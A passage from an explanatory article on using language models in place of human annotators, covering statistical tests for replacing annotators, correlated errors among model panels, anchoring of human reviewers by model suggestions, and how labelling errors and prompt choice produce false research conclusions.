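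The original experiment was meant to find out how bilingual speakers choose an article, and it found that they use *la* only about half the time with these nouns. As a substitute for the participants, the model was wrong by 33 points. Ferrazzo describes this result as the model outperforming people, but that would be true only if the researcher had wanted the gender of the Spanish translation, which a dictionary could supply.

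High agreement can also come from a codebook that measures something simpler than the requester intended. If a codebook for finding threats required annotators to mark every text containing the word "threat", alpha would be close to 1, but the annotators would mark news reports about threats and miss "I know where you live". Telling annotators to answer no whenever they are unsure can also raise agreement, but it hides the uncertain cases among the negatives.

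### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A requester without trustworthy reference labels can still compare the model with the people it would replace. Researchers have developed several statistical tests for this, all of which use human labels and account for disagreement among the people who gave them.

#### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 texts. For each text, the requester checks whether Ana's label or the model's matches more of Ben's and Carla's labels. Ana does better on 15 texts, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 73. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Ana on 85 texts and Ana does at least as well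 as the model on 88.

The model is 3 points behind but much cheaper, so the test allows a margin. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points when the annotators are crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, because replacing a more expensive annotator saves more money. A t-test then checks whether the data rule out a true deficit as large as the margin. The model beats Ana with a margin of 20 points (p is below 0.001), but not with a margin of 10 (p is about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05). The requester repeats this for Ben and Carla and corrects for having run three tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

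Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method. Results could differ within a single task, as when models rating images of skin lesions passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible annotator under this test always gives the majority answer. A model therefore loses credit whenever it is right and the majority is wrong. A requester can also make the test easier to pass by choosing poor annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask users to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

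#### The equivalence test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, check whether a model can join a group of annotators without changing how well the group agrees. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate alpha for the human group.
2. Replace one person's labels with the model's, calculate alpha again, and repeat for every member of the group.
3. Do both calculations on several hundred random resamples of the items, to see how much alpha varies by chance.
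4. Set a margin from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.
5. Run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall in alpha larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise larger than the margin. The model passes only if both succeed.

GPT-4o mini passed the test on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It failed when judging whether political statements about COVID-19 were true. Alpha there was nearly the same, at 0.098 for the people and 0.100 with the model, but the values varied too much for the test to rule out a larger difference.

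Both human figures are very low. On the political statements, replacing a person with random labels reduced alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090, partly because replacing one person matters less in a group of 43. The film ratings were people's own reactions, so low agreement there is no sign of poor work. Matching that level of agreement does not show that a model can label anything correctly.

#### How often models pass

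A model that makes a group agree more would fail the equivalence test, even if it did so by being more accurate. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, test only whether agreement falls too far. Their method draws three human labels for each item and replaces one with the model's, so it works even if different people labelled different items. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement:

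margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04. The model then passes if the data show that alpha stays above 0.56 after the replacement.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, although not every model could handle every kind. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, passed on 16 of the 20. On four datasets, no model passed with the standard prompt. One of these was on loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90 and the best model lowered it to 0.61. Even strong models therefore need testing on each particular task.

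One of the datasets, a collection of photographs of objects, came with separate labels that could be used to check the test. People were right 94% of the time on average. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Nine were at least as accurate as people. Eight of these passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. This is encouraging, but most requesters have no such labels, and recognising an object in a photograph is much less ambiguous than recognising climate security in a speech.

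The margin is too wide when people hardly agree. At a human alpha of 0.05, it is 0.095, so a model could pass even if it reduced alpha to slightly below zero. In simulations, random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, a standard that neither dataset in the equivalence study met. Passing means the model's labels are about as good as another person's from the same group, so they are useless if the group's labels are.

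### Reporting results when labels are ambiguous

Some texts will still have more than one defensible label after the requester has improved the codebook and chosen a good model. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that covers every defensible choice. Suppose a requester has 1,000 texts, of which 100 are ambiguous. Of the other 900, 270 are positive. If every ambiguous text were negative, the positive share would be

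270 ÷ 1,000 = 27%

and if every one were positive, it would be

(270 + 100) ÷ 1,000 = 37%

The true share of positive texts is between 27% and 37%, provided the labels on the 900 clear texts are right. A majority vote might mark 40 of the ambiguous texts as positive, which would make the estimate 31%, but where that estimate falls within the range would depend only on how the voters happened to lean. Collecting more texts of the same kind would not narrow the range, because 10% of them would still be ambiguous.

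The same reasoning applies to accuracy scores. Two annotators who label all 900 clear texts correctly could each score from 90% to 100% against a reference that gives each ambiguous text a single label. If a model scored 97% and a crowd worker 91%, the difference might come entirely from ambiguous texts on which both gave reasonable answers.

A requester can estimate the number of ambiguous texts without having people read them all. Several models label the full set, the requester flags the texts on which they disagree, and a person checks a random sample to correct the count. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of the 1,000 texts, and a person who reads 200 finds six ambiguous texts that were not flagged and two flagged texts that were clear. The flagged count for the sample is then four too low. Each text in the sample stands for five in the full set, so the corrected count is 80 + 4 × 5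 = 100. Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to call a text ambiguous whenever they cannot rule out another label, since missing ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow.

One study used 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to examine which countries present climate change as a security issue. The researchers read a random sample of 200 passages and classed 24 as ambiguous. An estimated difference between groups of countries could change direction depending on how they labelled the ambiguous passages. Two standard methods that gave every passage a single label produced much more precise estimates, but only because they ignored the ambiguity. Reporting a range of estimates also has a weakness, because people must still decide which texts are ambiguous. In this study, one author made the final decision on every disputed passage.

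## Errors that models share, and whether human reviewers catch them

Requesters can cheaply take a majority vote among several models, as they did with crowd workers. The vote helps less when the models are often wrong about the same items.

### Random and shared errors

Suppose ten models label 900 comments as hostile or not hostile. All ten mislabel the same 100 sarcastic comments. On each of the other 800, each model has a 10% chance of making a mistake, independently of the others. Each model is therefore wrong on about 180 comments, or 20%.

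A majority vote removes almost all the random mistakes, because it is tied or wrong only when at least five of the ten models make a mistake on the same comment. This happens on about one of the 800 non-sarcastic comments. The vote is still wrong on all 100 sarcastic comments, and adding more models of the same kind would not correct any of them. If all the mistakes had been random, the vote would have been wrong or tied on only about 30 of the 900 comments.

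The correlation between two models' errors, r, measures this overlap. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. In the example, two models are both wrong on 12% of the comments, whereas unrelated mistakes would coincide on 20% × 20% = 4%, so

r = (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

The number of independent annotators that n correlated ones are worth is

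n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

and the ten models are therefore worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. A hundred of them would be worth 1.98. The number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 2 here.

Averaging correlated labels reduces variance less than averaging the same number of independent labels. The formula gives the number of independent labels that would reduce it by the same amount, but it does not predict how accurate a vote will be. In the example, the vote is right on 89% of the comments and a single model on 80%, so the nine extra models may well be worth their low price.

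### How much the errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar tasks, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

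Some overlap in errors is natural, since everybody is more likely to get hard items wrong. To allow for this, Kohli simulated nine models that made independent mistakes but had the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items. Their vote was right about 94% of the time, so difficulty explained little of the shortfall. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But this comparison is biased in favor of people because the reference was the majority answer of the same group, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

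In the same study, using models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. Errors correlated at about 0.44 for two models from one company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common.

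*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern when newer models had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The table gives the results for 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Independent judges it is worth | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
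| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six large models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three most accurate models shared the largest part of their errors, but they made so few that their vote was still the best. A requester who chose the panel with the most independent judges would have picked the last one and lost nearly two points. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three most accurate models.

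Wrong reference labels may explain part of the correlation among accurate models. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong and two models made unrelated mistakes on 5% of the items, both models would usually appear wrong on the mislabelled items, and their measured correlation would be about 0.33 instead of 0. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong reference labels hardly changed the result for small models, but those models were already wrong more than a third of the time. The effect would be larger for models that are wrong 8% of the time.

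### When a vote is worth having

Liu and Hou are more optimistic about having models vote. In *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (2026), they had twelve small models sort passages from research papers into background, purpose, method, finding and other. On a dataset that already had crowd labels, the crowd workers were right 46% of the time and the models between 54% and 82%. Each model beat the workers on its own, so the comparison with people is weak evidence for the value of combining models.

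When Liu and Hou combined the models' labels with the workers', a plain majority vote scored 78.1%, below the best small model's 81.6%. Three methods that give more weight to annotators they estimate to be reliable scored 84.0%, slightly above GPT-4's 83.6%. Liu and Hou also built a new dataset of 12,277 passages, but its reference labels came from GPT-4, so any mistake a small model shared with GPT-4 counted as correct. Kim and colleagues found that using one model to grade others in this way inflates the scores of models less accurate than the grader.

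Other results on combining models are also mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges for product data from online shops, made by combining models with different prompts. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but most of the others often picked the same wrong option and outvoted it.

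A vote usually beats the average member of a panel, and it can beat the best member if the others are nearly as good and make different mistakes. The nine models in Kohli's main test averaged 67.5%, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a model picked at random. This helps a requester who can't tell which model is best, but one with a validation sample can find the best model and may not need the vote.

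### What must change in crowdsourcing methods

*Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many studies of language models overlook decades of research on crowdsourcing, and that researchers should draw on it when a model does a worker's job. The paper also stresses that models differ fundamentally from people, and presents adapting crowdsourcing methods to models as a new field of research. The evidence on shared errors suggests that these errors may be a good place to start.

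Methods for weighting annotators need the most care. The best known, Dawid-Skene, uses only the labels to estimate how often each annotator confuses one category with another, then gives reliable annotators more influence. It assumes that annotators err independently. If an eleventh model joined the ten in the earlier example and read the 100 sarcastic comments correctly, it would disagree with all the others on those comments, and the method would treat those disagreements as the new model's errors. In Kohli's main test, Dawid-Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below a plain vote.

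When one model disagrees with the rest of the panel, only labels from outside the panel can show that it is right. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the requester use a small set of trusted examples to estimate each model's accuracy, find the mistakes the models share and choose a voting method before applying it to new data. Their selection procedure led to a plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets they tried, so a complicated method is often unnecessary.

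Prompting the same model again adds less independent judgment than recruiting another crowd worker, because the model mostly repeats its earlier answers. Errors in the *SynthAVE* panel correlated at 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Adding new models also soon brings little benefit. Five of the nine models in Kohli's panel already supplied 90% of its independent votes.

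A model can pass every attention check and still misread every sarcastic comment, so its test questions should include the rare and difficult items that matter to the project. The requester should also repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model. Requesters have used bonuses and the threat of rejection to encourage careful work from people, but these have no obvious equivalent for a model.

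### Collapse onto a few labels

Models can share a general tendency as well as particular mistakes. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the comments following the same instructions. The table shows how many of the 500 received each label.

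| | Topic "other" | Sentiment "neutral" | Hateful | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 291 | 316 | 46 | 35 |
| Claude | 169 | 173 | 26 | 33 |
| ChatGPT | 427 | 446 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemini | 390 | 460 | 11 | 2 |
| Grok | 441 | 470 | 10 | 7 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok put most comments into the vaguest category. On average, the four models missed about 80% of the comments that people had marked as hateful and 75% of those marked as sarcastic. The models still agreed on most comments because they rarely labelled anything hateful or sarcastic. For sarcasm, their agreement was about what chance would produce, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of about zero.

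The instructions told annotators to choose "other", "neutral" or "no" when unsure, and Pramanik and colleagues blame this rule for the collapse. The rule may have contributed, but people followed it too and found five times as many hateful comments as ChatGPT did. On sentiment, Claude erred in the opposite direction, labelling 231 comments negative compared with 90 for people. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from the models' grasp of Bengali.

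Claude labeled about as many comments sarcastic as people did, but they may not have been the same comments. The four models applied the label 54 times in all. Their average miss rate implies that only 35 of these were on comments that people had also marked, and that the other 19 were false alarms by the human standard.

A requester can limit the damage by offering "unclear" as a separate answer, so that doubtful comments are kept apart from clear negatives and a person can review them. The problem also occurs outside Bengali. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared the majority answer from 20 model outputs with the majority answer from three crowd workers on harmful posts about US elections. The two matched well for clearly defined categories and less well for satire.

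### Whose view a model gives

When a question has no correct answer, such as whether a comment is offensive, a group of workers gives a range of answers, while a model typically gives one. Feng, Ding and colleagues argue in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that a single model underrepresents the variety of people's views. A requester also can't assume that the model's answer matches the majority's. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks* (2024) found that models' answers agreed more with those of annotators who held minority views than with those of annotators closer to the majority.

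A more precise approach is to name a group and ask the model what share of its members would find a comment offensive. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. At least 50 members of each group had said whether they found each comment toxic, and the model had to estimate the share who said yes. For women's views, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five women. A single model also estimated a group's view more accurately than a single person did, even if that person belonged to the group.

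Matching the average of four women's answers is a lower standard than it may appear. Suppose 60% of women would find a comment toxic. One woman's answer, counted as 0 or 1, has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging four women's answers reduces this to 0.24 ÷ 4 = 0.06, equivalent to being off by about 24 points. A model could therefore match four women on this comment by answering 36% or 84%. The average of fifty women's answers would typically be off by about 7 points.

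The general formula for the average of n estimates is

expected squared error = bias² + V × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

where bias is the consistent part of the error, V is the variance of a single estimate and r is again the correlation. The second part is V divided by the number of independent annotators. Randomly chosen members of a group who answer for themselves have no bias but a large variance, so their average keeps improving as more of them answer. A model's answers hardly vary, and asking again does nothing about its bias. Models are therefore most useful when the requester can afford only a handful of people.

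Models also estimate a group's views less accurately when the group is small or narrowly defined. Amin and colleagues found that the model's error rose as they added more characteristics to the description, such as education and race together, and was generally higher for less common groups. People were better than most models at telling which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Switching on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because the model began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people thought. These findings all concern toxicity and the safety of conversations, and views on politics or morals may be harder to estimate.

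### What reviewers do with suggestions

The usual remedy for all these errors is to have a person check the model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers, who gave more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five workers read each excerpt and chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "family and friends" as a reason for getting vaccinated.

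A control group worked without help. The other workers saw labels suggested by a model in one of three forms:

- a line of text headed "Suggested tags";
- the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI";
- labels already highlighted in the form.

In the control group, which did not see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the form. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 38% when the form highlighted them. A requester who measured only agreement would have concluded that the labels had become more reliable. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them.

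The workers' labels then served as the reference for scoring the model. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure similar to the TikTok study's macro-F1, was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. When the experiment was repeated with Llama's suggestions, the corresponding scores for Llama were 0.44 and 0.79.

Some of the increase could be a real improvement, since workers can easily overlook one of 20 labels and a suggestion may remind them of it. But GPT-4 and Llama often disagreed, with an F1 of only 0.62 between them, and each scored 0.79 against the workers who had seen its labels. The reference labels moved towards those of whichever model supplied the suggestions. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees.

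GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a researcher would have reported. In the control group, "basing decisions on data" was the least common reason for a decision about vaccination, with 4 excerpts. With the suggestions shown as text, it had 19 excerpts and tied for second place among people's inner motives.

The suggestions did not save time either. Workers spent 54 seconds on each excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident, but did no better or worse on questions that checked their understanding. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists may be harder to sway than crowd workers.

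A requester who wants to measure a model's accuracy should therefore have people label the validation sample before they see any suggested labels. Suggestions do less harm when people are only correcting finished labels, as long as nobody presents the corrected labels as an independent test of the model.

### Choosing which labels to review

Reviewing every label would cancel most of the saving, so requesters often send people only the items that the model labels with low confidence. This catches many random mistakes but misses confident ones, such as those in the TikTok study, because the model's confidence comes from the same interpretation of the text as its label. For example, a model that interprets "How lovely that they all moved here" literally will label the comment friendly with high confidence.

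Sending reviewers only the comments that models disagree on has the same weakness. In the example of ten models and 900 comments, the models would disagree on about 521. If reviewers read all of these and corrected every mistake, the 100 sarcastic comments would still be mislabeled, because all ten models gave them the same wrong label. They would make up more than a quarter of the 379 comments that nobody reviewed.

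Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of these. If their mistakes had been independent, unanimous errors would have been extremely rare. On the pairs that divided the models, the vote was wrong 36.9% of the time. A reviewer who corrected every error in the disputed pairs would have fixed about 251 of the 280 errors, but would have had to read about two thirds of the pairs.

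Requesters can detect the remaining errors by also reviewing a random sample of the labels the models agreed on. In the example, a sample of 50 from the 379 unreviewed comments would include about 13 errors. At the TikTok study's prices, three human labels for each of the 50 would cost less than $8. The other 87 errors would remain uncorrected, but the requester would know that something was wrong and could probably tell that the problem was sarcasm, since all the mislabeled comments are sarcastic.

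### Showing reviewers two conflicting answers

Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, describes a review design for copying names, addresses and consulting hours from scanned French medical directories of 1887 to 1906. It works as follows:

1. Two models from different companies read the same page. If they agree on a field, such as a doctor's address, the software accepts it.
2. If they disagree, a reviewer sees the original image and both answers, and decides what the field should say.
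3. A separate pair of models does the same work with another reviewer.
4. A final reviewer settles any field on which the two results differ.

In a test on one page with about 380 fields, single models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of the words wrong. The two first-round reviewers corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the word error rates after that round were 3.0% and 0.8%. The final reviewer corrected 16 fields, and the rate fell to 0.3%. The second pair also served as a check on people, since one reviewer had accidentally left a whole entry blank.

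Yi argues that two conflicting answers reduce anchoring because the reviewer has no single suggestion to accept. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of reviewers who saw only one answer. A reviewer may also assume that one of the two answers must be right. The directory splits the name "Taibout" across two lines with a hyphen, and both models in the first pair misread it as "Taitbout", so no reviewer saw it. In the second pair, one model gave "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout". This matched the first pair's answer, so the error reached the final data.

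The design relies on the two models making mistakes independently. Yi multiplies the first pair's error rates, 8.7% and 4.4%, and concludes that both models would be wrong on at most 0.4% of the fields. If their errors correlated at 0.39, as in the sentence-pair study, the figure would be about 2.6%. The correlation matters less for names and addresses, because a word can be misread in many ways and two models that are both wrong will often disagree. With yes-or-no labels, two wrong models always give the same answer. Two of the models in the earlier example would agree on the wrong label for 108 of the 900 comments, and reviewers would see none of those 108.

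When Yi applied the method to more pages, the reviewers checked 60 of the fields that the models had agreed on and found no errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. Each pair of models had agreed on more than 11,000 fields, so at that rate, more than 550 would be wrong.

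## How labelling errors become false conclusions

Researchers usually label posts to answer a broader question, such as how common hate speech is or whether one party's supporters are more hostile than another's. A mistake on a single post hardly affects the answer, but mistakes that mostly go in one direction can change it.

### How accurate labels can reverse a finding

Suppose a researcher uses a model to label 1,000 comments from supporters of each of two parties. The model labels 90% of the comments in each group correctly.

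| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile comments | 300 (30%) | 240 (24%) |
| Hostile comments the model misses | 90 | 20 |
| Harmless comments the model marks as hostile | 10 | 80 |
| Correct labels | 900 | 900 |
| Comments the model marks as hostile | 220 (22%) | 300 (30%) |

This could happen if party A's supporters often use sarcasm, which the model misses, while party B's supporters often quote insults to condemn them. Party A's supporters are actually more hostile by 6 points, but the model's labels make them look less hostile by 8 points. That false difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), and a larger sample would make the researcher more confident in it. Checking the overall total wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model marks 26% of comments as hostile and the true figure is 27%.

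The share that the model reports for a group is

measured share = true share − share missed + share of false alarms

so misses and false alarms cancel out if they are equally common. If all the errors go one way, labels that are 90% accurate can put each group's share off by 10 points and the difference between two groups off by 20. Errors can also create a difference where none exists, or hide a real one.

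Errors do less harm when the model makes them at the same rates in both groups. In that case,

measured difference = true difference × (share of hostile comments caught + share of harmless comments left alone − 1)

If both of these shares are 90%, the true difference of 6 points shrinks to 4.8 but keeps its direction.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the same problem with 10,000 patient records. In the simulation, a researcher tests whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug, and an annotator reads the notes to find the reactions. The true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.00.

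| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three annotators came closest to the truth. The other two had almost the same accuracy as each other but were wrong in opposite directions.

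Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight models in place of the human annotators. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, whose essays human graders had scored. The programme's estimated effect on social studies essays was 0.44 with the human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the human one.

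The other study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Using labels from crowd workers, the study found that it did, by about 24 percentage points. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight gave the opposite result. The crowd workers may have made mistakes too, so the comparison can't show which estimate is right. But a researcher who used only one model would not have known that another would reverse the finding.

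The direction of a model's errors determines which false conclusion results. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) notes that a lenient model can make a platform look safer than it is, while a model that favours neutral labels can make public opinion look less polarised than it is. The models that labelled most Bengali comments neutral would have understated polarisation in this way.

Agents that prepare data for analysis can cause similar damage. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), models wrote scripts to recode survey data. The data recoded by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right regression coefficients. The worst, Ministral 3 14B, made a recoding error that changed the estimated effect of economic activity on income from −£38.64 to £10.60. Its scripts ran without warnings and the data looked normal, so only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset revealed the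 error.

### How often conclusions go wrong

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to false conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and ran 18 models on them, with five to seven prompts for each task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example, that Conservative manifestos contain more economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

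They ran the same regression once with the human labels and once with a model's labels, and counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.05. The model's labels could lead to four types of error:

- **False positive (Type I):** the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels do not.
- **False negative (Type II):** the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels do not.
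- **Wrong sign (Type S):** both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions, as in the example of the two parties.
- **Wrong size (Type M):** both show a significant difference in the same direction, but the model's labels make it too large or too small.

The overall error rate in the table covers the first three types. It gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not.

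| Source of labels | Overall error rate | False positives | False negatives | Wrong sign | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | not measured |

Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. The smallest models did so in about half, hardly better than random labels would do. A significance test at the usual threshold should give false positives in only 5% of cases where there is no difference, but GPT-4o's labels gave them in 26%. When GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, its estimated size was within 10% of the figure from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

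The usual quality checks were poor predictors of false conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Conclusions were no more reliable on tasks where human annotators agreed closely. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee sound conclusions either, because that test compares individual labels without accounting for which group each text belongs to.

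The error rates depend on treating the human result as the truth, although it is also an estimate. If p is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, the study counts a false negative even though the two estimates may be almost identical. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so disputed readings probably don't explain most of the errors. But for many of the tasks, only one person had labelled each text, so disputed texts could not be identified.

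#### Choosing the result

A researcher can also exploit these errors through p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Models make this very easy because each new prompt is in effect a new annotator. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that gave a false positive. Where there was a real difference, they found at least one that hid it in 98.1% of cases and at least one that reversed it in 68.3%.

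Much of this follows from the number of combinations a researcher can try, which was at least 90 for each task. With a 5% false-positive rate, 90 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Tests on the same texts are not independent, but a researcher can still choose which of many results to report. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination gave a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Some combination nearly always gave the right answer too, so a reader who sees only one published result cannot tell whether it is correct.

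Together, the predictors that Baumann and colleagues tested explained just 15% of the variation in errors, too little to forecast reliably which conclusions would be wrong. Whether the analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57% of that explained variation, the task for 21%, closeness to the significance threshold for 10% and labelling performance for 8%. Including examples in the prompt accounted for only 0.1%, and the amount of detail in the prompt for even less.

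Rewording a prompt can produce almost any result, yet the choice of prompt predicts little about the risk of a false conclusion, because no style of prompt is reliably safer than another. Any rewording changes some labels, and if p is near 0.05, a few changed labels are enough to move it across that threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the risk of a false positive was close to 70%. Better prompts may also help indirectly by improving the labels, but the analysis counted that effect under labelling performance.

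### Repetitions with 2026 models

The 18 models in that study are now old, and GPT-4o was among the best of them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, ran a smaller test with five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. They used each model, with and without examples in the prompt, to label three political science datasets that people had already labelled in full.

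One study used tweets by members of the US Congress to test whether Republicans are more uncivil than Democrats. Based on the human labels, Republicans were estimated to be less uncivil. All ten sets of model labels gave the opposite result, and eight of the ten results were statistically significant. GPT-5.5-mini, prompted without examples, produced the worst set. It mislabelled 48% of the tweets, and its errors depended strongly on the member's party.

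The models erred in the same direction partly because they shared many errors. For an average pair among the five best sets of labels, both were wrong on 52% of the tweets that at least one got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%. A researcher who repeated the analysis with several models would have seen them agree and might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

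The other two datasets gave better results. GPT-5.5 with examples came very close to the human estimate of how newspaper reports of political threats changed over time, while some other models exaggerated the trend and one understated it. The best models matched the human result on attack advertising in election campaigns, and others exaggerated it. The test shows that recent models can still reverse a finding, but three datasets are too few to give an error rate comparable to the 31%, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera chose two of them because model performance on them varied a lot.

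Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used questions with known answers instead of human labels as the standard. They asked 20 models, released between August 2025 and May 2026, whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The true share of AI-written reviews is presumably zero, because public language models were not yet widely available. They also asked the models which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories. The correct answer should be the second day about half the time. For each question, they tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings.

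For the peer reviews, a result counted as a false effect if a model attributed at least 3% of them to AI, which happened in 23 of about 200 cases. Small changes in procedure could matter a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of the reviews to AI when it read them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it read them in batches of ten. The five most recent models stayed below 3% in every case.

The food diaries give weaker evidence. About 180 cases were tested, and 44 reached the 53% threshold for a false effect, but a model guessing at random on 100 diaries would reach it nearly a third of the time. Only two cases, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the 59% required by an ordinary significance test.

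Thomas and colleagues propose a safeguard against p-hacking. The researcher publishes the prompt, the settings and a list of eligible model families in advance, then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so the prompt cannot be tuned to that model. In about 73% of the cases where a combination of prompt and settings had produced a false effect, the effect disappeared with the next model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, and the method detected real effects about as often as a second run on the same model. It would not have helped with the tweets from Congress, though, because every model made the same kind of mistake.

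### Correcting a share

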